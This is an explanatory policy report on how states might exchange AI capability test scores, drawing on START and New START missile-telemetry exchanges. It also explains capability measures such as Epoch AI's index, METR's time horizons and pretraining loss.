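# Exchanging AI capability test results between states

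## Why states might exchange test scores instead of counts

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement that one state gives another, under an agreement, about what it has or does. Most declarations list things that a person could in principle go and count. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year each side sent the other its current figures, base by base. The other side could look at the same silos by satellite, and could send inspectors up to 18 times a year to see whether the missiles on a base matched the list. (Russia stopped taking part in 2023, well before the treaty lapsed.)

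Exchanging figures is meant to reduce guesswork between rivals. A defence ministry that does not know how many missiles its rival has will tend to plan for a high number, and the rival will see the build-up and plan for a higher one. A figure that both sides believe removes one reason for doing so. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They reduce mistrust or miscalculation, for example by exchanging information, without necessarily limiting states' forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the diplomatic use of the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In the Act, 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and to let observers watch, both on a voluntary basis. The Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military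 information.

Two states could do something similar with AI by agreeing on a set of tests and telling each other how well their AI systems perform on them. No known agreement between states does this.

### Why counting works badly for AI

Counts are less useful for AI models than for missiles, which each need a factory, a crew and a physical site. A trained model is a computer file that can be copied at almost no cost, and the number of copies running at once depends on how many chips the owner gives them that day. An honest declaration of "10,000 running copies" could therefore be wrong by the next morning.

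Counting distinct models is not much better, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, each in a version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so a list of models by size would not distinguish these two versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Meta reported 53% for the older chat model and 82% for the newer one.

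States could declare the countable inputs to AI, above all chips and data centres. But a rival who learns how many chips a country has learns only how large the effort is, and still has to guess what it produced. Missile counts were useful partly because missiles of one type are much alike and each side had a fair idea of what one could do. Some of that knowledge came from exchanging telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. With AI, nobody knows what the system can do, so it makes some sense to declare that directly.

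### From a model to a declared number

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to how it tends to behave. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) illustrate the difference with nuclear physics. The ability to produce information about the subject is a capability, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure, and a model that refuses may well be as capable as one that answers.

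Capability evaluations usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' work to get its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Much of that work goes into scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 programming tasks when it has to answer at once, and 55 when scaffolding lets it run its code, read the error messages and try again. Both scores are accurate, but better testers might have reached 70, so a score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

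A declaration of test scores would then come about in roughly this way:

1. The state chooses a model. It has to decide which of the systems on its territory the declaration covers, including any that a company uses internally and has not released.
2. Someone tests the model on the agreed tasks, with a stated amount of elicitation.
3. The testers compute a score from the results, perhaps the share of tasks solved, perhaps one number that combines many benchmarks.
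4. The government declares the score to the other state, along with as much about the method as it is willing to give away.
5. The other state interprets the number, which means working out what it implies for its own security, and looks for ways to check it.

Exchanging missile counts is much simpler than exchanging AI test results. A state counts its missiles and sends the total to its rival, which compares it with satellite images. With test scores, the states also have to agree on a scoring rule, and satellites cannot be used to check the results.

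A less obvious difference is that a general staff knows how many missiles it has, while a government may not know what the AI models in its own country can do, since companies build most of them. Shoker and colleagues report a worry among participants in their workshop that policymakers might struggle to give assurances abroad about capabilities they were unaware of at home. The developers may not know either, because testers discover some abilities only when they look for them. So a state could declare a badly wrong number in good faith, and a rival that later found this out would have trouble telling whether the state had lied.

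### Informing a rival and checking a limit

Discussions of such exchanges mix up transparency, which means informing a rival, and verification, which means checking that a state complies with a limit. Shoker and colleagues, who take their categories from a list by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, also list transparency separately from "observation and verification", but they note that many measures fit more than one category.

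"Our best model solves 62% of the cyberattack tasks" is transparency. If two states agreed that neither would build a model that solves more than 80% of them, then finding out whether a given model stays under 80% would be verification. (Leaders of AI companies have proposed limits on capability for companies.)

Test scores need to be more precise when they are used to enforce a limit than when they are only meant to inform. A rough figure is still informative, and it matters little whether the true value is 58% or 62%. But if there is a limit of 80%, the difference between 79% and 81% determines whether a state complies, and a state close to the limit has a reason to test its model less thoroughly. An exchange without a limit still needs some way of checking scores, though a less strict one, because states won't be reassured by scores they don't believe. Even a score they believe may not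 reassure them if it is high.

States might not agree even to transparency. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that expose too much of their national capabilities. They argue that rivals can still share safety work and keep the rest to themselves, because research on safety is largely separate from research on performance. That is a reasonable argument for many confidence-building measures, but it does not help with exchanging test scores, since a capability score is information about performance, which their argument lets states hold back.

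### Proposals that come close

Discussions of confidence-building measures for advanced AI models usually start from a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Their list of measures includes crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and ends with "dataset and evaluation sharing".

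That last item would involve sharing test material rather than scores, and the tests would measure behaviour. Shoker and colleagues have in mind AI companies sharing collections of requests a model ought to refuse, for example about chemical or biological weapons, so that everyone can measure refusals against a common benchmark. They also note that American arms export rules restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, and that many companies avoid the problem by testing only on uncontrolled material. An exchange of scores would face the same obstacle, because two states that wanted a common test of weapons knowledge would first have to show each other the questions.

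A more modest idea elsewhere in the proceedings is for states to share their procedures instead of facts about particular systems. A state would give away less than a score does if it described the baseline tests it runs before adopting a system, published the minimum performance it requires, or merely named the officials who approve worrying capabilities.

UNIDIR asked states what they thought. In late May 2024 it brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups and had them rate a list of possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. Puscas reports the averages, some of which are:

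| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices for AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Fund or sponsor training for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Publish information on how legal reviews of such weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

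Sharing best practices in testing did well, with a rating of 3.5, but that measure covered only the voluntary publication of methods and lessons learned. Exchanging scores was not an option on the list, so the rating doesn't show how delegates would have viewed it. The ratings for measures on legal reviews are probably a better guide. Delegates were somewhat more willing to pay for other people's training than to publish information about reviews, and Puscas suggests that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. They would presumably be even less inclined to share results. This is weak evidence, because the gap is only 0.3 points and Puscas describes the survey as illustrative of the states that took part.

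The delegates also discussed whether confidence-building measures for AI are possible when AI has no agreed definition. One reply was that states had developed such measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. A vague term does little harm in a hotline agreement or a code of conduct, but it is a bigger problem for test scores, because states can't interpret a score of 62% until they agree on what it is a percentage of.

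The proposal that gives benchmarks the largest role is Ian Reynolds's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It argues that experts from interested states should jointly develop benchmarks for AI in national security. One benchmark could test whether models that advise on foreign policy lean towards escalation. Another could confirm that early-warning systems work as expected and cannot set off an accidental nuclear launch. These benchmarks mostly test tendency and reliability, so a good result is good news for everyone, including the rival, unlike a high score on a cyberattack benchmark.

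Reynolds expects verification to be a key difficulty and sees two reasons states might hold back. They may hide systems that perform poorly to protect their reputation, or they may not take part at all, to avoid revealing what they can do. If the same applies to capability scores, both weak and strong states have reasons not to share them. Reynolds argues that governments will have to create incentives to take part, and that repeated dealings make cooperation easier to sustain. That may be right, but it leaves open what the incentives would be.

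### Diplomacy in late 2026

None of the diplomacy under way in early December 2026 involves exchanging scores. The talks between the United States and China come nearest.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and agreed to keep talking about AI safety. A proposal emerged for the two sides to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal came from the US, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Washington, and the White House announced both a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's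 preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of mid-November, the channel's staff had not been identified in public statements either (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

An alert channel reports events, so two states could run one for years without learning how capable each other's models are. The US-China dialogue leaves more room to share that information, at least on paper. In a November 10 speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. These are methods rather than results, but two states would need some common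 ground on methods before they could make sense of each other's results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. No separate session of the dialogue has been publicly reported since then, and the two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

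British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would cover people's ability to step in and overrule AI systems, the reporting of incidents, and safety checks by independent bodies. These checks would presumably produce test results, but the plans described so far don't include sending them to other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan also needs the support of the United States and China. Xi had urged the two countries at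 Shenzhen to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

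## Missile test data as a precedent

The United States and Russia have previously exchanged results from missile flight tests. When either country test-flies a long-range missile, instruments on board measure such things as acceleration, temperature and the moment each stage separates. The missile broadcasts these readings, known as telemetry, to receivers on land or at sea, and engineers use them to work out how it performed. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, describes this process. Under the START treaty of 1991, the two countries exchanged recordings from their flight tests for 15 years. They exchanged far fewer under its successor, New START.

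### Why START needed telemetry

START limited what each side's missiles could carry as well as how many there were. The U.S. State Department's text of the *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads, and a combined throw-weight of 3,600 metric tons for its deployed missiles. Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can send towards its target, including warheads, decoys and the device that releases them. Satellites that can count silos can't measure it.

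Telemetry let each side estimate the weight of the other's missiles. If a motor produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and the missile accelerates at 20 metres per second squared, the motor must be moving 5 tonnes, so an analyst who knows the thrust can work out the weight. Telemetry also shows warhead releases, because a missile with several warheads manoeuvres before releasing each one. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists launch weight, throw-weight, burn time and the number of these manoeuvres among the things telemetry reveals.

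SALT II, signed in 1979, had banned states from hiding telemetry where this would impede verification. But it didn't specify which data were needed for verification, so the country doing the testing decided what to encrypt. START replaced this rule with a detailed procedure.

### The procedure for each flight

The US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, gives the original timetable. For an ordinary flight test, the exchange went roughly like this:

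1. Before the launch, the testing state announced the radio frequencies it would use and whether it would encrypt anything.
2. During the flight, it broadcast all its on-board measurements openly. It could choose what to measure, but it could not jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store the data in a capsule to avoid broadcasting it.
3. Within 50 days, it handed over recordings of everything the missile had broadcast, and pointed out any gaps or poor stretches.
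4. By the same deadline, it explained how to read the recordings, down to the number of bits in a word and the order of the bits. For acceleration, stage separation and warhead release, it also supplied the factors for converting readings into physical units.
5. It also supplied an acceleration profile, which it calculated itself from all the relevant measurements.
6. The receiving state had 45 days to complain that a recording was incomplete or unusable. The testing state then had 30 days to explain the problem or send a new copy. The two could take anything still unresolved to a joint commission.

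The two sides later extended their deadlines. The amended version of the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives the testing state 65 days to hand over its data and 45 days to answer a complaint. The department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* allows 60 days to make a complaint. The amended telemetry protocol also requires the acceleration profile to be accurate to better than 0.1 metres per second squared, with at least five values per second of flight.

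Each state needed the right equipment to play the other's recordings, so each had to demonstrate its playback equipment and give the other a chance to acquire it. Under an annex to the *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the United States and Russia would also each deliver playback equipment to the other's territory, install it and make sure it worked, at the supplier's expense. The supplier would provide training and spare parts on request, at the recipient's expense.

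The treaty left some room for secrecy. Each side could encrypt data or store it on board during at most eleven flight tests a year. Encryption was allowed only for former and retired missile types, plus two flights a year of a single existing type. Even then, it could cover only the front section, which carries the warheads, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Neither side could encrypt data about how the stages worked, so the other side could still get the information it needed to estimate throw-weight. On-board storage was mostly for the part of re-entry when hot gas around a warhead's casing blocks radio signals. The American Minuteman II was exempt because it already stored such data throughout its flight and would have been expensive to redesign.

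The joint commission later banned each country from publishing the other's data, a rule set out in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*. Each country could still publish its own data, and officials could see the other side's data if they needed it for treaty work. A state could therefore share data with its rival without making it public, and an exchange of AI scores could include the same rule.

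### Turning a minimum into an agreed number

A flight test gives only a lower bound on what a missile can do. A missile that carries 3,900 kg over the required distance can carry at least that much, and its owner may know that it could carry more. An AI system's test score is likewise a lower bound on its capability.

START dealt with this through a counting rule. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, each missile type's "accountable" throw-weight was the greatest that any missile of that type had demonstrated in a flight test. If a later flight carried more, the figure rose for the whole type, though for types that already existed the treaty capped such increases at 21% of the initial figure. The two sides therefore had to agree only on what a missile had done so far, not on its true maximum.

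By itself, this rule would reward a state for testing its missiles with light loads. The negotiators therefore required that the accountable value for a new type be no lower than the greatest weight that, by calculation, the missile could deliver over 11,000 km, or 9,500 km for a submarine-launched missile. The state developing the missile used its own methods for the calculation, but it had to assume full fuel tanks and almost no fuel left at the end. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, another part of the US commentary, explains that this minimum was meant to stop a state from registering a new missile well below its real potential.

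The same commentary shows how much work it took to define a fair test:

- Soviet negotiators worried that a prototype might show a throw-weight that the finished missile couldn't match. The first seven flights of a new type therefore didn't count, unless one of them beat the later flights by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less.
- A state could have tested a heavy load and dropped part of it just before the engine shut down, so that this part didn't count. The definition of payload therefore included anything released once the missile was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed.
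- One formula, which gave a higher throw-weight, applied to missiles whose last stage released the warheads itself. In the American view, the two sides had negotiated it for a single Soviet missile, the SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviets declared that they had no missiles of that kind. The United States accepted the lower figure for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to contest similar designs later.

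If the two sides disagreed about a throw-weight, the declared value stood until the joint commission settled the matter.

START counted warheads differently. For existing missile types, it used the number in a database the two sides had agreed on, rather than the greatest number seen in tests. For new types, it used the greatest number of re-entry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) that the missile had carried in a test flight. A practice release counted toward this number even if nothing came off the missile.

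Many new types also had a minimum warhead count. The state took 40% of the accountable throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, and rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kg and re-entry vehicles of 190 kg, this is 1,600 divided by 190, or about 8.4, so the missile would count as carrying at least eight warheads even if it had only flown with three.

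A state also could not later test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The missile might still be able to carry more, but the state would normally have to test it with the extra warheads before relying on them, and its rival would probably notice the test.

Two states could apply the basic rule to AI. If one of them declares that its best model solves 62% of the agreed cyberattack tasks, the agreement could treat 62% as the official figure until a later test of the same model gives a higher one. Nobody would have to prove that 62% was the model's limit.

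The AI version would be less reassuring than the missile version. Engineers can calculate roughly how much a rocket will lift from its fuel, engines and weight, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate the best score a model could reach, so states would have no basis for setting a floor. A required amount of testing effort might partly replace one. Users can also get more out of a model after the declaration, for instance with better scaffolding, without a visible test programme. The official figure could stay at 62% for months while the people using the model knew it was out of date.

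### New START's smaller exchange

New START, signed in 2010, did not limit throw-weight. It counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check by looking, so nobody needed flight tests to set the number. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supported the treaty.

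Russia would have preferred to stop sharing telemetry altogether. It argued that the old rules had become unfair because Russia was developing new missiles and broadcasting new data, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sides began to settle the dispute in January 2010, when senior American officials went to Moscow. The United States gave up the general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to share data from a few flights a year.

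| | START | New START |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights covered | All flight tests | An agreed equal number, at most five a year for each side |
| Who picked them | No choice to make | The state that flew the missiles |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed on any launch the state didn't plan to offer |
| Deadline for handing over data | 50 days after the flight, later 65 | 60 days after a yearly decision about the previous year's launches |
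| Acceleration profile | Required | Not on the list of required data |
| Needed to check a limit | Yes | No |

The rules in New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information* made the exchange slower and gave each state more control over what it shared. A state had to decide before a launch whether it might share the data, because it could not encrypt data from a flight it meant to offer. But it made its final choice the following year, when it knew how all the flights had gone. That choice could come as late as the end of April, so data from a January launch might not arrive for almost 18 months.

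The two sides didn't use the full allowance in the early years either. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) provided for data on one launch by each side, and the Commission's 2013 decision did the same.

Critics in the United States thought this was close to worthless. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, argued that Russia would probably share data only on its aging missiles and could encrypt the rest, so American understanding of its new missiles would decline over time. The US government answered that no limit in the treaty depended on telemetry and that the exchange was meant to promote openness. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence agencies had also found the older exchange useful, and such data may have kept each side from assuming the worst about the other's missiles.

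The government was right that it could check the treaty's limits without telemetry. But this doesn't really answer the critics, whose complaint was about what the United States would learn. Data on an old missile does little to prevent worst-case guesses about a new one. The commission's decisions for 2012 and 2013 specify only the number of launches, so they don't show whether Russia chose old missiles, though the rules allowed it to. An AI exchange would have the same problem if each state could choose which models to declare.

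### How the exchange ended

On February 28, 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending New START, a step the United States considered legally invalid. On June 1, the State Department said it would stop providing telemetry. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the department reasoned that the treaty called for an exchange on an agreed number of launches, but Russia refused to meet in the commission where the two sides would have to agree on that number. The United States would not hand over data unilaterally. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 confirms that no exchange took place that year.

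When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). However, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

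New START made the exchange of missile test data unusually easy to stop, although the war in Ukraine and the wider collapse in relations would probably have ended any such exchange. START required each side to hand over data from every flight test. Under New START, the two sides had to agree on an exchange each year, so either could block it by staying away from the meeting. States that want an exchange of AI test scores to survive a year of bad relations would do better to specify the tests and dates in the agreement itself.

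### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of START's methods would carry over well. A telemetry recording is unreadable to anyone who doesn't know its format, so the negotiators described words, frames and playback machines in detail. An AI test score needs a similar amount of explanation. A score of 62% could come from one attempt per task or a hundred, with or without internet access, at a cost of a few cents or a few hundred dollars. States would have to exchange these details along with the score, and perhaps the testing software too. The duty to point out gaps in a recording would also be worth copying, so that states disclose runs that crashed or tasks that the testers left out.

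An AI test score, however, is much weaker evidence than telemetry, which was raw data that the receiving state could use for its own calculations. The acceleration profile is the part of START's exchange that most resembles a declared AI score, because the testing state calculated it. But the other side received the recordings with the profile and could compare the two.

The closest AI equivalent of those recordings would be a full log of each test, including every prompt and every action and answer from the model. With such logs, a rival's experts could rescore the test and might notice that the model had failed half the tasks for some trivial reason. States would probably hesitate to share them, because the log of a successful cyberattack test shows how to carry out the attack.

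The biggest difference is that a state can watch a rival's missile tests with its national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other sensors) and record the missile's broadcast for itself. The recordings that arrived weeks later under START were partly a better copy of data the receiving state already had, which made forgery risky. Even when a state stored re-entry data on board, it had to broadcast some of the same measurements afterwards when it could, so that the other side could check that the recording was authentic. For each new missile type, START also required two flight tests announced in advance, at least 30 days apart, which gave the other side time to prepare its sensors.

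An AI test takes place inside a data centre and gives off no signal that another state could record in this way. A rival can't tell whether the test happened, which model the developer tested or how many times it ran the test before reporting a result. START's rule that a state must hand over data from every test would therefore be very hard to enforce for AI. Flight tests are expensive and fairly rare, while a company can repeat an AI test a thousand times in private and declare whichever result suits its government. Released models are an exception, because the rival can often test them itself. For a model that its developer keeps internal, the receiving state would have to rely almost entirely on the other government's word, unless it could send people to watch the test or run it.

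Russia's complaint about unequal burdens would probably also recur. A state developing new systems reveals more by exchanging test data than a state running old ones, so in AI the leading country would reveal the most. New START addressed the complaint by letting each side choose which of its launches to share data on. If an AI agreement did the same, the leading country could comply by sharing scores from last year's model.

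## General measures of capability

The START negotiators could state in kilograms how much each missile could carry. AI capability has no such unit, so two states that wanted to declare a single number for a model would first have to agree on what it measures. They could adopt one of three measures that researchers and companies already use: an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, or how well a model predicts text.

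### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 30% on a hard test may take more ability than 70% on an easy one. Examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they address it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that does the same for AI models and benchmarks. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks and builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues.

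In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula linking them is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but models outside a narrow range all score close to 0% or 100%.

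Two models can be placed on one scale without taking the same test. Suppose a benchmark called Easy has a difficulty of 130 and one called Hard has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Country A tests its best model only on Easy, and it scores 73%. The formula places that model at 140, 10 points above the difficulty of Easy. Country B tests its best model only on Hard, and it scores 38%, which places it at about 145, 5 points below the difficulty of Hard. Country B's model is therefore rated higher, although its test score is little more than half that of Country A's model.

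This only works if someone knows that Hard is 20 points harder than Easy, which can be worked out from models that took both tests. If a third model gets 88% on Easy and 50% on Hard, it must be 20 points above the difficulty of Easy and exactly at the difficulty of Hard, so the difficulties are 20 points apart. One such model would be weak evidence, and in practice nobody knows the slopes in advance either. Epoch AI's software therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the whole table of results, and gives each model a score with a 90% interval. If no chain of shared tests connected the two countries' models, any comparison between them would be a guess.

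The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the predicted scores would stay the same if 1,000 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them were doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (an OpenAI model from 2025) at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. A state that declared a capability of 155 would be placing its model above GPT-5 by a quarter of the distance between those two models.

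A score on Epoch AI's capabilities index is rather abstract, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the receiving state could convert it into expected benchmark results. For example, a model with a score of 150 should get about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

An agreement between states to declare such a number would need to name a fixed version of the data, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, and a model's value can change even when the model hasn't. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a state whose model solved nearly everything on the agreed tests would have no number to declare.

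The choice of benchmarks matters more. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal and public data. Two states that each applied the formula to their own secret tests would have the same problem, even if they did the arithmetic correctly. Epoch AI itself calls the underlying research "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together" and lists like-for-like scoring among the things that still need work.

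### METR's time horizon

An index value means little to a defence minister, who would probably find hours of human work easier to grasp. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability in such hours. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

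METR first has people with relevant expertise do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and times them. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. Where nobody succeeded, METR uses an estimate. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index uses the same curve, but here the difficulty of a task comes from timing people, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the scores of other models.

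A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6 should succeed at about 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It should have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 24 minutes. Its government could therefore truthfully declare a horizon of either two hours or 24 minutes, so an agreement would have to specify the success rate. The two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person two hours, not that it can do whatever a person does in that time.

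The human timings are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons under different assumptions about these timings. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than other experts by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A declared horizon of 10 hours could then really be about 4 hours or 23 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

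If both states used the same tasks and the same human times, these errors would distort a comparison between them less than the numbers themselves, because an error in timing a task would affect both models in the same direction. If each state instead timed its own engineers, a horizon of 10 hours in one country might correspond to 20 in the other.

Results also depend somewhat on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set and different testing software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new values differed from the old ones but generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

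The margins of error are much wider for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A rival state that received this result in a declaration couldn't tell whether the model could handle most of a day's work or more than a week's.

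Cotra, who works at METR, also wonders whether the concept still makes sense for very long tasks. A project that takes one person a year usually consists of many shorter tasks, just as a maths test with a hundred questions consists of a hundred thirty-second tasks. If all long projects were like that, a model that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, and a horizon of a thousand hours would mean little more than one of a hundred. Cotra thinks this is probably only partly true, since people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding of the whole project.

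METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

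The models did much better on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, than on tasks that need judgment, so a single time horizon can't describe both. If a state declared a horizon based on coding, its rival would overestimate how well the model could, for example, plan a research programme. The human times for the longer tasks are also estimates, presumably because paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. Relying on estimates removes some of the measure's original appeal.

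### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as maths and programming. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage.

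*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how pretraining loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 40%, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or about 0.92. At 90%, it would be about 0.11. The pretraining loss is the average loss over all tokens in a text the model hasn't trained on. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

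Loss would be convenient for states to declare because the tester only has to read off probabilities, which leaves little room for dispute about prompts, scaffolding or the number of attempts. Loss also keeps falling long after models start getting everything right on ordinary benchmarks. However, as Raschka notes, it measures prediction rather than success at tasks, although the two have correlated surprisingly well.

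AI companies rarely published their models' losses before November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by loss, and accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%.

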